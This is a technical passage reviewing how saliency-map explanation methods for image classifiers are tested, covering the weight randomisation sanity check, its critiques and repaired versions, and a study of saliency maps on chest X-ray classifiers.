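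This works only if the patches are small, because the number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that a 3-by-3 patch in three colours needs on the order of a thousand filters at most. In a fully connected layer, the patch is the whole image. On an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons still gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

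The proof assumes that all patches have the same norm $\lVert y\rVert$, but the norms of real patches vary. Without this assumption, the map is a sum of patches, each divided by its own norm, which evens out the brightness. With patches of three pixels and the signal 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, both flat halves become 1.73, while the four pixels around the step become 1.46, 1.11, 2.17 and 1.84. For a grey image, the theory therefore predicts a map closer to a line drawing than to a faithful copy, which fits the resemblance between guided backpropagation and an edge detector.

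In a trained network the recovery is only partial. The first layer usually learns filters that respond to edges, so most patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. Nie and colleagues showed this with VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 16 layers of weights. They kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and made the rest random. More of the background disappeared from the map as more convolutional layers kept their trained weights. Randomising the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference.

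This agrees with the corrected result of the 2018 test, in which the maps from guided backpropagation depended on the weights of the lower layers but not the higher ones. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when early layers were random.

The loss of the class has a separate cause. Nie and colleagues found that the neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 all send back nearly the same picture, $F(x)$. The layers above can only combine these pictures with non-negative weights $h_m$, which gives

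$$\sum_mh_mF(x)=\Big(\sum_mh_m\Big)F(x)$$

Rescaling the map for display removes the factor in front, which is the only part that depended on the class. In one example, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

### Why other backward rules lose the class

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that start with the score of a class and divide it among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer, until it reaches the pixels. One popular rule, the $z^+$-rule, counts only positive contributions. If $h_j$ is the activation of lower neuron $j$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight towards upper neuron $i$, then neuron $i$ passes on to neuron $j$ the share

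$$Z_{ji}=\frac{\max(w_{ij}h_j,0)}{\sum_k\max(w_{ik}h_k,0)}$$

All these shares are zero or positive, so each step back through the network multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues show that after many such multiplications, the pattern of relevance barely depends on the values it started from.

Imagine a network with two neurons in every layer, where the two at the top stand for "cat" and "dog". Each column of the product is the finished map for one of them. With one, two and three layers, we might have

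$$Z_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad
Z_1\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.58&0.46\\0.42&0.54\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}0.58&0.46\\0.42&0.54\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.556&0.496\\0.444&0.504\end{pmatrix}$$

The cat map and the dog map differ at each pixel by 0.3 with one layer, 0.12 with two and 0.06 with three. Each new column is a weighted average of the previous two, so it lies between them. If sixteen layers each left 40 per cent of the difference, less than a millionth of it would remain.

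Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, which has the form $c\gamma^{\mathsf T}$. Their proof requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. (The identity matrix, for example, passes each neuron's relevance to a single neuron below and never mixes anything.) Whatever relevance $v$ enters at the top, a rank-one matrix returns a multiple of the same picture $c$:

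$$c\gamma^{\mathsf T}v=(\gamma^{\mathsf T}v)\,c$$

The last layer determines the prediction, but once the map is rescaled, changing that layer can at most flip the map's sign. Randomising the last layer did sometimes flip it, so Sixt and colleagues compared the original map with both the new map and a sign-flipped copy of the new map, and recorded the higher similarity.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, which slows the convergence. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the convergence directly. For 200 photographs, they sent random relevance vectors back from the final layer and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On VGG-16 and the 50-layer ResNet-50, the similarity was at least 0.99 for most of the altered rules. For the $z^+$-rule, the median was practically 1 even on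 a network with six layers.

The maps matched the theory's predictions. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the $z^+$-rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across the photographs, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Negative entries can prevent the collapse. The columns of

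$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

are at right angles, and they stay at right angles however many times we multiply the matrix by itself. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients pass signals back through the network's actual weights, positive and negative, and they do not converge in this way. Neither does gradient times input, although it still prints the photograph on the map. Grad-CAM avoids the long chain of matrices because it stops at the last convolutional layer.

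DeepLIFT is the only altered rule in the study that did not converge. It explains how a network's output differs from its output on a reference image, and it tracks positive and negative relevance separately. Negative weights can move relevance between the two. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that the exchange had prevented convergence. A version of LRP that gives negative contributions much more influence also converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

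The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so each step is more than a matrix multiplication. Sixt and colleagues treat guided backpropagation as a different failure and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

They suggest that researchers overlooked the problem partly because the usual test photographs show a single object. If a photograph shows only a dog, a map that ignores the class will still highlight the dog. They also accept that the problem may do little harm in some applications, such as Alzheimer's disease, where local features of a brain scan are enough to predict the diagnosis and there is no competing object.

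### Letting classes compete for each pixel

Gupta and Arora looked at gradient times input maps for all ten digits on one image of a 3. The 3 was clearly visible in every map, including the maps for "5" and "7", and many pixels had positive scores for several digits at once. They propose comparing the maps of all the classes and keeping only the pixels where the chosen class has the strongest score.

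A pixel with a positive score for the chosen class stays in the map only if its score is no higher for any other class. A pixel with a negative score stays only if its score is no lower for any other class. All other pixels are set to zero. For instance, a pixel with a score of 0.3 for "boxer" and 0.5 for "tiger cat" is set to zero in the boxer map, because it supports the cat more than the dog.

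Such a comparison makes sense only if the scores of different classes are on the same scale. Without biases, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every class score in a ReLU network, and more generally $S_c(\lambda x)=\lambda S_c(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda=1$ gives

$$x\cdot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}=S_c(x)$$

so the pixel scores in each map add up to the score of its class. Most networks do have biases. Gupta and Arora found that for a randomly chosen photograph on VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, the sum still rose roughly in line with the class score, though they have no theory for this.

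When the weights are random, no class has a special claim to any pixel. Gupta and Arora argue that with $k$ classes a pixel then becomes zero with probability $1-1/k$. This counts only the highest score, but their rule also lets the chosen class win with the lowest negative one. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that a pixel survives is

$$\frac2k\big(1-2^{-k}\big)$$

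The remedy depends heavily on having many classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 0.2 per cent of the pixels survive, and the map is practically blank. With ten classes, 20 per cent survive. With two, such as "disease" and "no disease", 75 per cent survive, so competition would do little to remove the printed photograph.

On a trained network the map should not go blank, because the gradient of the predicted class is correlated with the photograph. The pixel scores add up to the class score, which is often two to four times as large for the predicted class as for the others. Gupta and Arora add that each class concentrates its scores on a small share of the pixels. If that share is 20 per cent, two classes would compete for only 4 per cent of the image. But with 999 independent rivals instead of one, at least one would compete for almost every pixel, so the map must survive mainly because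 the predicted class has larger scores. Gupta and Arora themselves call their model simplistic.

The remedy changed the test results. On VGG-19, gradient times input still showed a bird after several blocks had been randomised, while the competitive map was almost blank once the final layer was randomised. Randomising any other single layer had the same effect. Adding competition to LRP on VGG-16 removed much but not all of the bird. In the label randomisation test, which used a version of AlexNet trained on shuffled MNIST labels, the digit 3 was visible in the ordinary map but not in the competitive one.

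This is useful in practice, since a viewer who gets an almost blank map has a warning that the network may have learned nothing.

Gupta and Arora's evidence on whether the maps of trained networks became more accurate consists of example images, and they describe the quality of the competitive maps as "comparable" to that of the originals. Competition deletes some pixels from a map and leaves the rest unchanged, so the map improves only if the deleted pixels were irrelevant. Some of them may be relevant. For example, fur could be a strong reason for the network to prefer "boxer" to "sports car", but if the fur supports another breed slightly more, the rule removes it from the boxer map. The resulting map is closer to showing what favours "boxer" over every other class than to showing everything that raised the boxer score.

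One could try to measure accuracy by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and checking how far the network's output falls. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found that which method scores best depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Gradient times input came first when they were replaced with the dataset average, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came first when they were replaced with random colours. Another approach retrains the network after each deletion. Sixt and colleagues point out that in this test integrated gradients, which does not converge to rank one, did as badly as guided backpropagation, and both did worse than choosing pixels at random.

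## Disputes over the weight randomisation test

Critics of the weight randomisation test generally accept that a map meant to explain a network should depend on the network's weights. They object to how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps, the images they used, and the order in which they randomised the layers. Each of these choices affects which saliency methods appear to fail.

### Signs and black pixels

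Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, responded to the earlier version of the work in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They discussed only integrated gradients on MNIST. They argued that the experiment hadn't shown the maps to be untrustworthy, not that the maps were trustworthy.

The experiment had produced a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the maps of trained and randomised networks. Sundararajan and Taly traced this to taking absolute values and counting the black pixels. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero in both maps. In a simulation, two random vectors of 784 positive numbers (one for each pixel in an MNIST image) had a correlation above 0.8 when only half the positions were set to zero in both.

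They then compared maps of 50 random digits in three ways while randomising the network from the output layer down:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Stays close to 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that aren't black | Drops sharply once the output layer is random, then levels off near 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | Falls to 0 |

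The value of 0.4 comes from multiplying by the image. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by random numbers and found an average correlation of 0.424, so the unsigned map keeps a trace of the image even inside the strokes.

Sundararajan and Taly call the near-perfect correlation an artefact of the baseline. That is fair if the question is whether the scores depend on the weights. But the black pixels stay blank in the printed map too, so the high correlation reflects something a viewer would see. They also attribute the visual similarity to the use of absolute values, and recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. In their examples, parts of a handwritten 8 then switch sign as the weights become random, and strokes that were uniform in the original map become disjointed. They concede that it isn't clear how viewers interpret such differences.

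They also point out that rescaling each map for display hides the sum of its scores (the total change in the output), which approached zero in their examples as more layers were randomised. This warning sign may be less dependable than it looks, because the random weights came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and such small weights shrink a network's outputs. Larger random weights could produce large sums that are just as meaningless.

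Adebayo and colleagues later published signed correlations that also fell to zero, so the two sides agree about the numbers. They disagree about whether a method should count as sensitive to the weights if randomising them changes the signs in its saliency maps but leaves the outline intact.

### Maps without the multiplication

Researchers can also leave out the multiplication that makes the photograph visible in an integrated gradients map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared maps with and without this step while randomising an Inception network's weights from the top layer down.

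Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, but with it they kept the structure of the photograph and their SSIM scores were almost twice as high. Rank correlation fell to nearly zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised. Depending on the metric, one could therefore report from the same maps either that the multiplication matters a great deal or that it makes no difference.

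Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested eight methods without the multiplication. All the methods that leave the gradient rule intact were sensitive to the weights, as were DeepLIFT and a variant of it. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which alter the backward pass, remained insensitive. The sample was small (ten images for the averaged scores), but the result separates two problems that the 2018 test had not distinguished. Leaving out the multiplication removes the insensitive part of integrated gradients and gradient times input, whereas the problem with guided backpropagation is in its backward rule.

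Without the factor, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. The map then shows what the network is sensitive to, but not how much each pixel contributed to this particular score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps both with and without it.

They repeated the test on text, using BERT, a language model they had trained further to label sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients scores every number, and the researchers added up the scores for each word. This time the maps changed with or without the multiplication, and their median cosine similarity to the original was close to zero. They explain that the lists have no visible structure, such as the outline of an object, and that positive and negative scores tend to cancel when added.

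They conclude from this that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. However, they used cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images, and their rank correlations were close to zero for both. It is safer to conclude that a row of word scores has no outline that could remain after the weights are randomised.

### Images with only one thing to mark

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that even a perfect saliency method might give similar maps for a trained network and one with random weights. In an MNIST image, the random network may respond mainly to the digit because nothing else is there, and the trained network has to use the digit too. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object in the centre.

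They propose testing the method on several tasks that could involve the same image. If $\theta_t$ stands for weights trained on task $t$ and $\theta'$ for random weights, the quantity of interest is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\Pr(t\mid x)\,\big[E(x,\theta_t)-E(x,\theta')\big]$$

where $\Pr(t\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ came from task $t$. The 2018 test considered only the natural task for each image.

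Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem as confounding, since the task determines both the images and what the trained network learns. The term is debatable because the experimenter keeps the image fixed and sets the weights directly, so only the weights can cause a difference between the maps. Their argument doesn't depend on the term, since a method may still be insensitive to the weights on one task and sensitive to them on another.

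To show this, they designed tasks where a trained network should look at something different from a random one:

- **Missing halves.** They deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
- **Digits and shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 per cent accuracy. On the same image, the maps for the first network highlighted the digit and those for the second the shape.
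- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed a photograph from one group of five classes, such as an espresso, beside one from another group, such as a baboon. A ResNet-18 learned to name the object from the first group, with about 77 per cent accuracy. Its maps marked only the espresso. A random network's maps marked both photographs, and so did the maps of an ImageNet network without the extra training.

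Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave correct maps in these examples. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Their evidence is limited to example maps from these two methods, with no measurements across a test set.

The pairs task result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on what a network has learned, but it doesn't contradict the narrower finding that the maps barely depend on the top layers. The correct answer in the pairs task never depends on the baboon, so the network can learn to suppress it in any layer, including the convolutional layers that guided backpropagation depends on. A harder test would randomise only the top layers of this network and check whether the baboon reappears in the map. Another would train a network to recognise both objects and produce a map for each,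 as in the earlier comparison of a dog and a cat.

### A conflict with occlusion tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which hides the regions that a map scores highest and measures how far the network's output falls. A map does better on this test if the output falls faster. They replaced each photograph's 30 highest-scoring regions, one by one, with the same regions from a blurred copy. According to the preprint (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, three networks, and regions 8 or 15 pixels across.

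In the test that adds randomness to the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test, which adds randomness to the network, guided backpropagation did worse than those three. Binder and colleagues found this reversal surprising because both tests add randomness.

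The occlusion result isn't decisive either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding regions of an image makes it unnatural, and that the scores depend on how the regions are hidden. Blurring also destroys the edges that guided backpropagation tends to highlight. On photographs of a single object, a map that outlines the object could score well even if it contained nothing specific to the network. The published comparison includes only saliency methods. Adding an edge detector's output would have shown how well such a map scores.

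Binder and colleagues nevertheless identify two real problems in the randomisation test that could contribute to the conflict.

### Noisy maps look sensitive

The randomisation test counts a low similarity between the maps as a good result. But two unrelated images of noise also have a low similarity. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose scores don't vary in opposite directions, the expected SSIM is lowest when the scores are uncorrelated. For any small patch, its size is then at most

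$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

which is close to zero wherever the maps have visible contrast. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared distance between maps.

A simple example shows what this does to the test. Suppose that a map consists of an outline that is the same for every network, plus noise that depends on the weights. If the outline has variance $v_o$ and the noise has variance $v_n$, the correlation between the maps of two networks is

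$$\frac{v_o}{v_o+v_n}$$

Without noise, the correlation is 1 and the method fails. If we add only noise, with nine times the variance of the outline, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the method appears to pass easily.

Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise. In the preprint's measurements for the gradient and integrated gradients, the squared distance between the original and randomised maps was close to 2, the value for uncorrelated maps with an average score of zero. Binder and colleagues call this conspicuous. But a noise-free map whose content changed completely would also give a value near 2, so we can't use this distance to distinguish noise from a complete change in content.

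Randomisation can itself make saliency maps noisier. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised their image classifier, its maps became much worse at predicting the effect of small changes to the input. They attribute this to the randomised network being less smooth and having noisier gradients, and note that it depends on how one draws the random weights. Some of the change in a gradient map may therefore come from this roughness rather than the loss of what the network had learned.

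### What randomising the top leaves in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. They write the network as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ is the random layers above. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on that pixel, so a faithful map must assign it no relevance before and after randomisation.

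They illustrate this with VGG-16, keeping the weights up to layer 12 and randomising the rest five times. LRP maps of the three test photographs retained features such as the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed mostly blank. A map of the activations at layer 12, which don't depend on the randomised layers, already showed much of this pattern.

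Pixels that $\phi$ does respond to also keep some of their relative importance. Suppose that a neuron in the first random layer receives one group of large activations and one group of small ones, with every large activation at least $K$ times as big as every small one. The random weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. Given that the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most

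$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{large}}}{n_{\text{small}}}}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{large}}$ and $n_{\text{small}}$ are the sizes of the groups. For $K=10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3 per cent. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is still only about 9 per cent. So places with strong activations usually continue to dominate, whatever the random weights are.

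The theorem concerns a single neuron and does not establish whether a contribution keeps its original sign. This is consistent with the integrated gradients results, in which outlines and signs behaved differently. Binder and colleagues therefore consider the test especially misleading when it uses absolute values.

The test is also harder to interpret on networks such as ResNet, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal had bypassed the random layer. The LRP map hardly changed, and a large change would have made it less faithful. This objection applies mainly to single-layer randomisation, because the first step of the cascading test already scrambles the class scores.

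Zero similarity is therefore the wrong target when lower layers keep their trained weights. But Binder and colleagues don't calculate how much similarity a faithful map should retain, so we can't tell whether guided backpropagation retains too much. Their argument also can't explain why guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for two classes in a fully trained network, where no layer is random.

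They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation changes the maps, not to rank methods. They also suggest ignoring pixels that the lower layers don't respond to, removing the part of the map that comes through skip connections, or randomising from the image upwards. They admit that some of these changes would have to be tailored to each type of network, whereas anyone can apply the original test to any network.

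### Two repaired versions

Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, who worked on the Binder study, helped develop two new versions of the test, which was originally named the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) calls them Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT.

Smooth MPRT averages out noise before comparing the maps. The experimenter adds slight noise to the photograph $N$ times, averages the resulting maps for each network, and computes the similarity of the averages:

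$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x_i,\theta),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x_i,\theta')\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM, and the random weights $\theta'$ replace the trained ones layer by layer, starting with the layer closest to the image. The results stabilise with around 50 noisy copies.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging considerably raised the SSIM scores of gradient and SmoothGrad maps, so these methods looked less sensitive to the weights. The scores of guided backpropagation and the $z^+$-rule barely changed. This supports Binder and colleagues' claim that noise had made the gradient methods seem more sensitive than they were.

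The advantage it gave them was small, though. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so roughly nine tenths of it remained. Averaging may not have removed all the noise, but the noise it did remove explains little of the difference between the methods.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random. The experimenter sorts a map's scores into bins by size. If $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$, the complexity is the entropy $H=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$, which is zero when all the pixels fall into one bin and highest when they are spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative rise:

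$$q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{H(E(x,\theta'))-H(E(x,\theta))}{H(E(x,\theta))}$$

For example, a map with 90 per cent of its pixels in one bin and 10 per cent in another has an entropy of 0.325. If randomisation changes the shares to 70 and 30 per cent, the entropy rises to 0.611, and the method scores 0.88. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network produces more random predictions, so a faithful map should look more random too.

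This version avoids the bias towards noise, but it ignores where the pixels are. If randomisation moved the highlighted area from a dog to a cat without changing the distribution of scores, the result would be zero. For the competitive maps of Gupta and Arora, the result would be negative, because they go almost blank when the weights are random and a blank map has very low entropy. A method that already produces noisy maps for trained networks also has less room for its entropy to rise.

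Hedström and colleagues ranked ten saliency methods, plus a control that assigns random scores, using both the original test and Efficient MPRT. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The rankings changed considerably between the two tests. Guided backpropagation, for instance, moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best in all four settings.

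The random control consistently ranked lower with Efficient MPRT than with the original test, as it should. But in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it, so the ranking isn't a good reason to choose one method over another.

To see whether the new versions were more reliable, Hedström and colleagues checked how stable their results were under slight disturbances of the image or the weights, and how clearly those results changed under severe ones. They combined these checks into a score from 0 to 1 for each of 16 combinations of settings and methods. Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine combinations and Smooth MPRT in seven. The original test never came first, but the averages are close, at 0.65, 0.62 and 0.61. Many of the individual differences are also small compared with their variation between runs.

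The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten pass the yes-or-no version of the test. This is a problem for the recommendation to use only that version, because a test that counts any change as a pass excludes an edge detector but none of the ten methods. The yes-or-no result is more informative for particular layers, as the corrected 2018 result for guided backpropagation showed.

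### How recent papers use the test

The original procedure remains in use despite these criticisms. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, the 2025 paper that applied the cascading test to its own maps, reports both rank correlation and Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. After the classification layer was randomised, rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson correlation. The maps therefore appear more dependent on that layer when measured by rank correlation.

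DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists the weight randomisation test in an online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, together with the changes proposed by Binder, Hedström and their colleagues. The catalogue also describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues, in which the experimenter shifts the input values and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. The maps should stay the same because the network's output doesn't change. Gradient times input can fail this test, because the pixel values change while the gradients don't.

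A test like this may partly meet Gupta and Arora's call for less disruptive checks. Binder and colleagues also complained that a network with random top layers is unlike any network people use in practice, which makes it unclear what we can learn from its maps about a trained network.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat failures of the randomisation tests as one of several known problems, alongside sensitivity to the baseline, manipulation by adversaries and disagreement between methods. They trace these problems to choices that papers often leave unstated, such as the baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. The dispute over integrated gradients on MNIST shows why such reporting matters, since the black baseline alone determined the scores of most pixels.

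### Which findings from 2018 still hold

The strongest finding is that a clear outline of the object is poor evidence that a network has learned anything about it. Sundararajan and Taly's own simulation supports this, because multiplying brightness by random numbers reproduced the similarity that remained between their unsigned maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found the same outline in photographs, and it disappeared when they stopped multiplying by the input.

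The finding that guided backpropagation barely depends on the top layers also holds. Its maps for different classes of a trained network are nearly identical, which supports the finding independently of the randomisation test, and both results have a mathematical explanation. But Yona and Greenfeld's tasks are evidence against the broader advice never to use the method for debugging. Guided backpropagation may reveal that two networks use different parts of an image, even though it can't show why a network scored "boxer" above "tiger cat".

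Integrated gradients and gradient times input can pass or fail depending on whether one looks at the signs or the outline, so a bare "pass" or "fail" for either method means little. The same is true of Grad-CAM, whose maps changed visibly in 2018 but had some of the highest SSIM scores. Rankings are the least reliable results. The gradient's lead over guided backpropagation in the randomisation test shrinks slightly when one averages out the noise, and reverses in the occlusion test and under Efficient MPRT.

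## Saliency maps on medical scans and on models with planted flaws

A saliency map can change with a network's weights and still mark pixels that the network didn't use. To check for this, researchers need an independent idea of what the map should mark. On medical scans they have used outlines that experts drew around signs of disease. In other experiments they planted a misleading feature in the training images, confirmed that the network had learned it, and checked whether the maps marked it.

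### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on networks that classify chest X-rays. Their preprint, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), gives the full results.

They used two public datasets. One has 10,675 X-rays, with an outline traced around any pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung). The other has 14,863 X-rays, with rectangles around signs of pneumonia. The networks, an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121, were trained on ImageNet and then on the X-rays. Given a randomly chosen sick patient and a randomly chosen healthy one, these networks give the sick patient the higher score 89 to 94 per cent of the time.

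Seven of the methods are the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The eighth, XRAI, divides the image into small regions, scores each region with integrated gradients, and joins the highest-scoring ones into larger areas.

The researchers measured localisation by ranking each map's pixels by score and computing the area under the precision–recall curve. As pixels are selected from the highest score down, precision is the share of selected pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that has been selected. A map that ranks every pixel inside the outline above all others scores 1, while random noise scores roughly the fraction of the image that the outline covers.

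They compared the maps with the output of a network trained specifically to find the abnormality, and with the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

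Only XRAI did significantly better than the average outline, which is a fixed picture of where such abnormalities usually are and depends on neither the network nor the X-ray. A doctor could have found the abnormality at least as well from that picture as from any of the other seven methods.

This is a serious failure if doctors use the maps to find disease, and Arun and colleagues note that clinical researchers do use them that way. It's weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks. The outlines show where the disease is, but the network was trained on labels for whole images and could have learned to use anything that tended to appear with the disease. For example, patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube, and much of the tube may lie outside the outline. If a network recognises the tube, a faithful map will mark it and get a poor score.

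### Passing by a few thousandths

For the weight randomisation test, the researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3 from the top layer down and compared the final map with the original by SSIM. To set a threshold for each method, they averaged the SSIM within 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passed if the SSIM between its original and fully randomised maps was below that average.

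Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Some of the verdicts were very close:

| | SSIM after randomisation (pneumothorax) | Highest SSIM that passes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | Fail |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | Pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | Fail |

The limits are uncertain. For guided backpropagation, the reported spread is 0.076. If this is the standard deviation across the 50 pairs, the average has a standard error of about $0.076/\sqrt{50}\approx0.011$, nearly three times the margin by which the method passed, so another 50 pairs could easily have reversed the result.

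Guided backpropagation passed, but its SSIM fell below the limit only when the randomisation reached the lowest layer. This fits the method's known insensitivity to the upper layers, even though the pass also seems to contradict the 2018 result.

The limit can be easy to meet because chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in roughly the same position. In the pneumonia data, Guided Grad-CAM's maps for different X-rays had an average SSIM of 0.564. The method therefore passed with an SSIM of 0.494 after randomisation, even though that is fairly high for a comparison with the map of a network that has learned nothing.

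A method can pass the randomisation test, because its maps change when the model's weights are randomised, even if training did not improve its localisation. On pneumonia, guided backpropagation passed, but its maps matched the rectangles marking the disease no better with trained weights than with random ones (p = 0.6). SmoothGrad also passed on pneumonia, and its maps matched the rectangles significantly better with random weights.

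XRAI, by contrast, failed the randomisation test on both datasets, but its maps located disease significantly better with trained weights. The maps must therefore depend on the weights in a way that matters to a viewer. The high SSIM may come from the outlines of XRAI's regions, which would stay visible if XRAI always divides the same X-ray in much the same way.

### Retrained copies and other architectures

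Repeatability means that two copies of a network, trained separately from different random starting weights, produce similar maps. Reproducibility means that two different architectures, here Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, produce similar maps. Arun and colleagues set the pass mark for both at an SSIM of 0.5, halfway between no similarity and identical maps. The table shows the datasets on which each method passed.

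| | Beats the average outline | Weight randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
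| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, with 0.176 and 0.270. Two separately trained localisation networks agreed much more closely on pneumothorax, with an SSIM of 0.976, but this probably overstates their agreement, because a pneumothorax is small and most of their output is flat and close to zero.

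It is hard to judge a saliency method by its repeatability. An edge detector would be perfectly repeatable because it ignores the network. Conversely, two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and then their maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps of two networks need not agree, but they consider some stability desirable. A doctor would want it too, since otherwise the explanations for the same diagnoses would change when a hospital replaced its software with a retrained copy.

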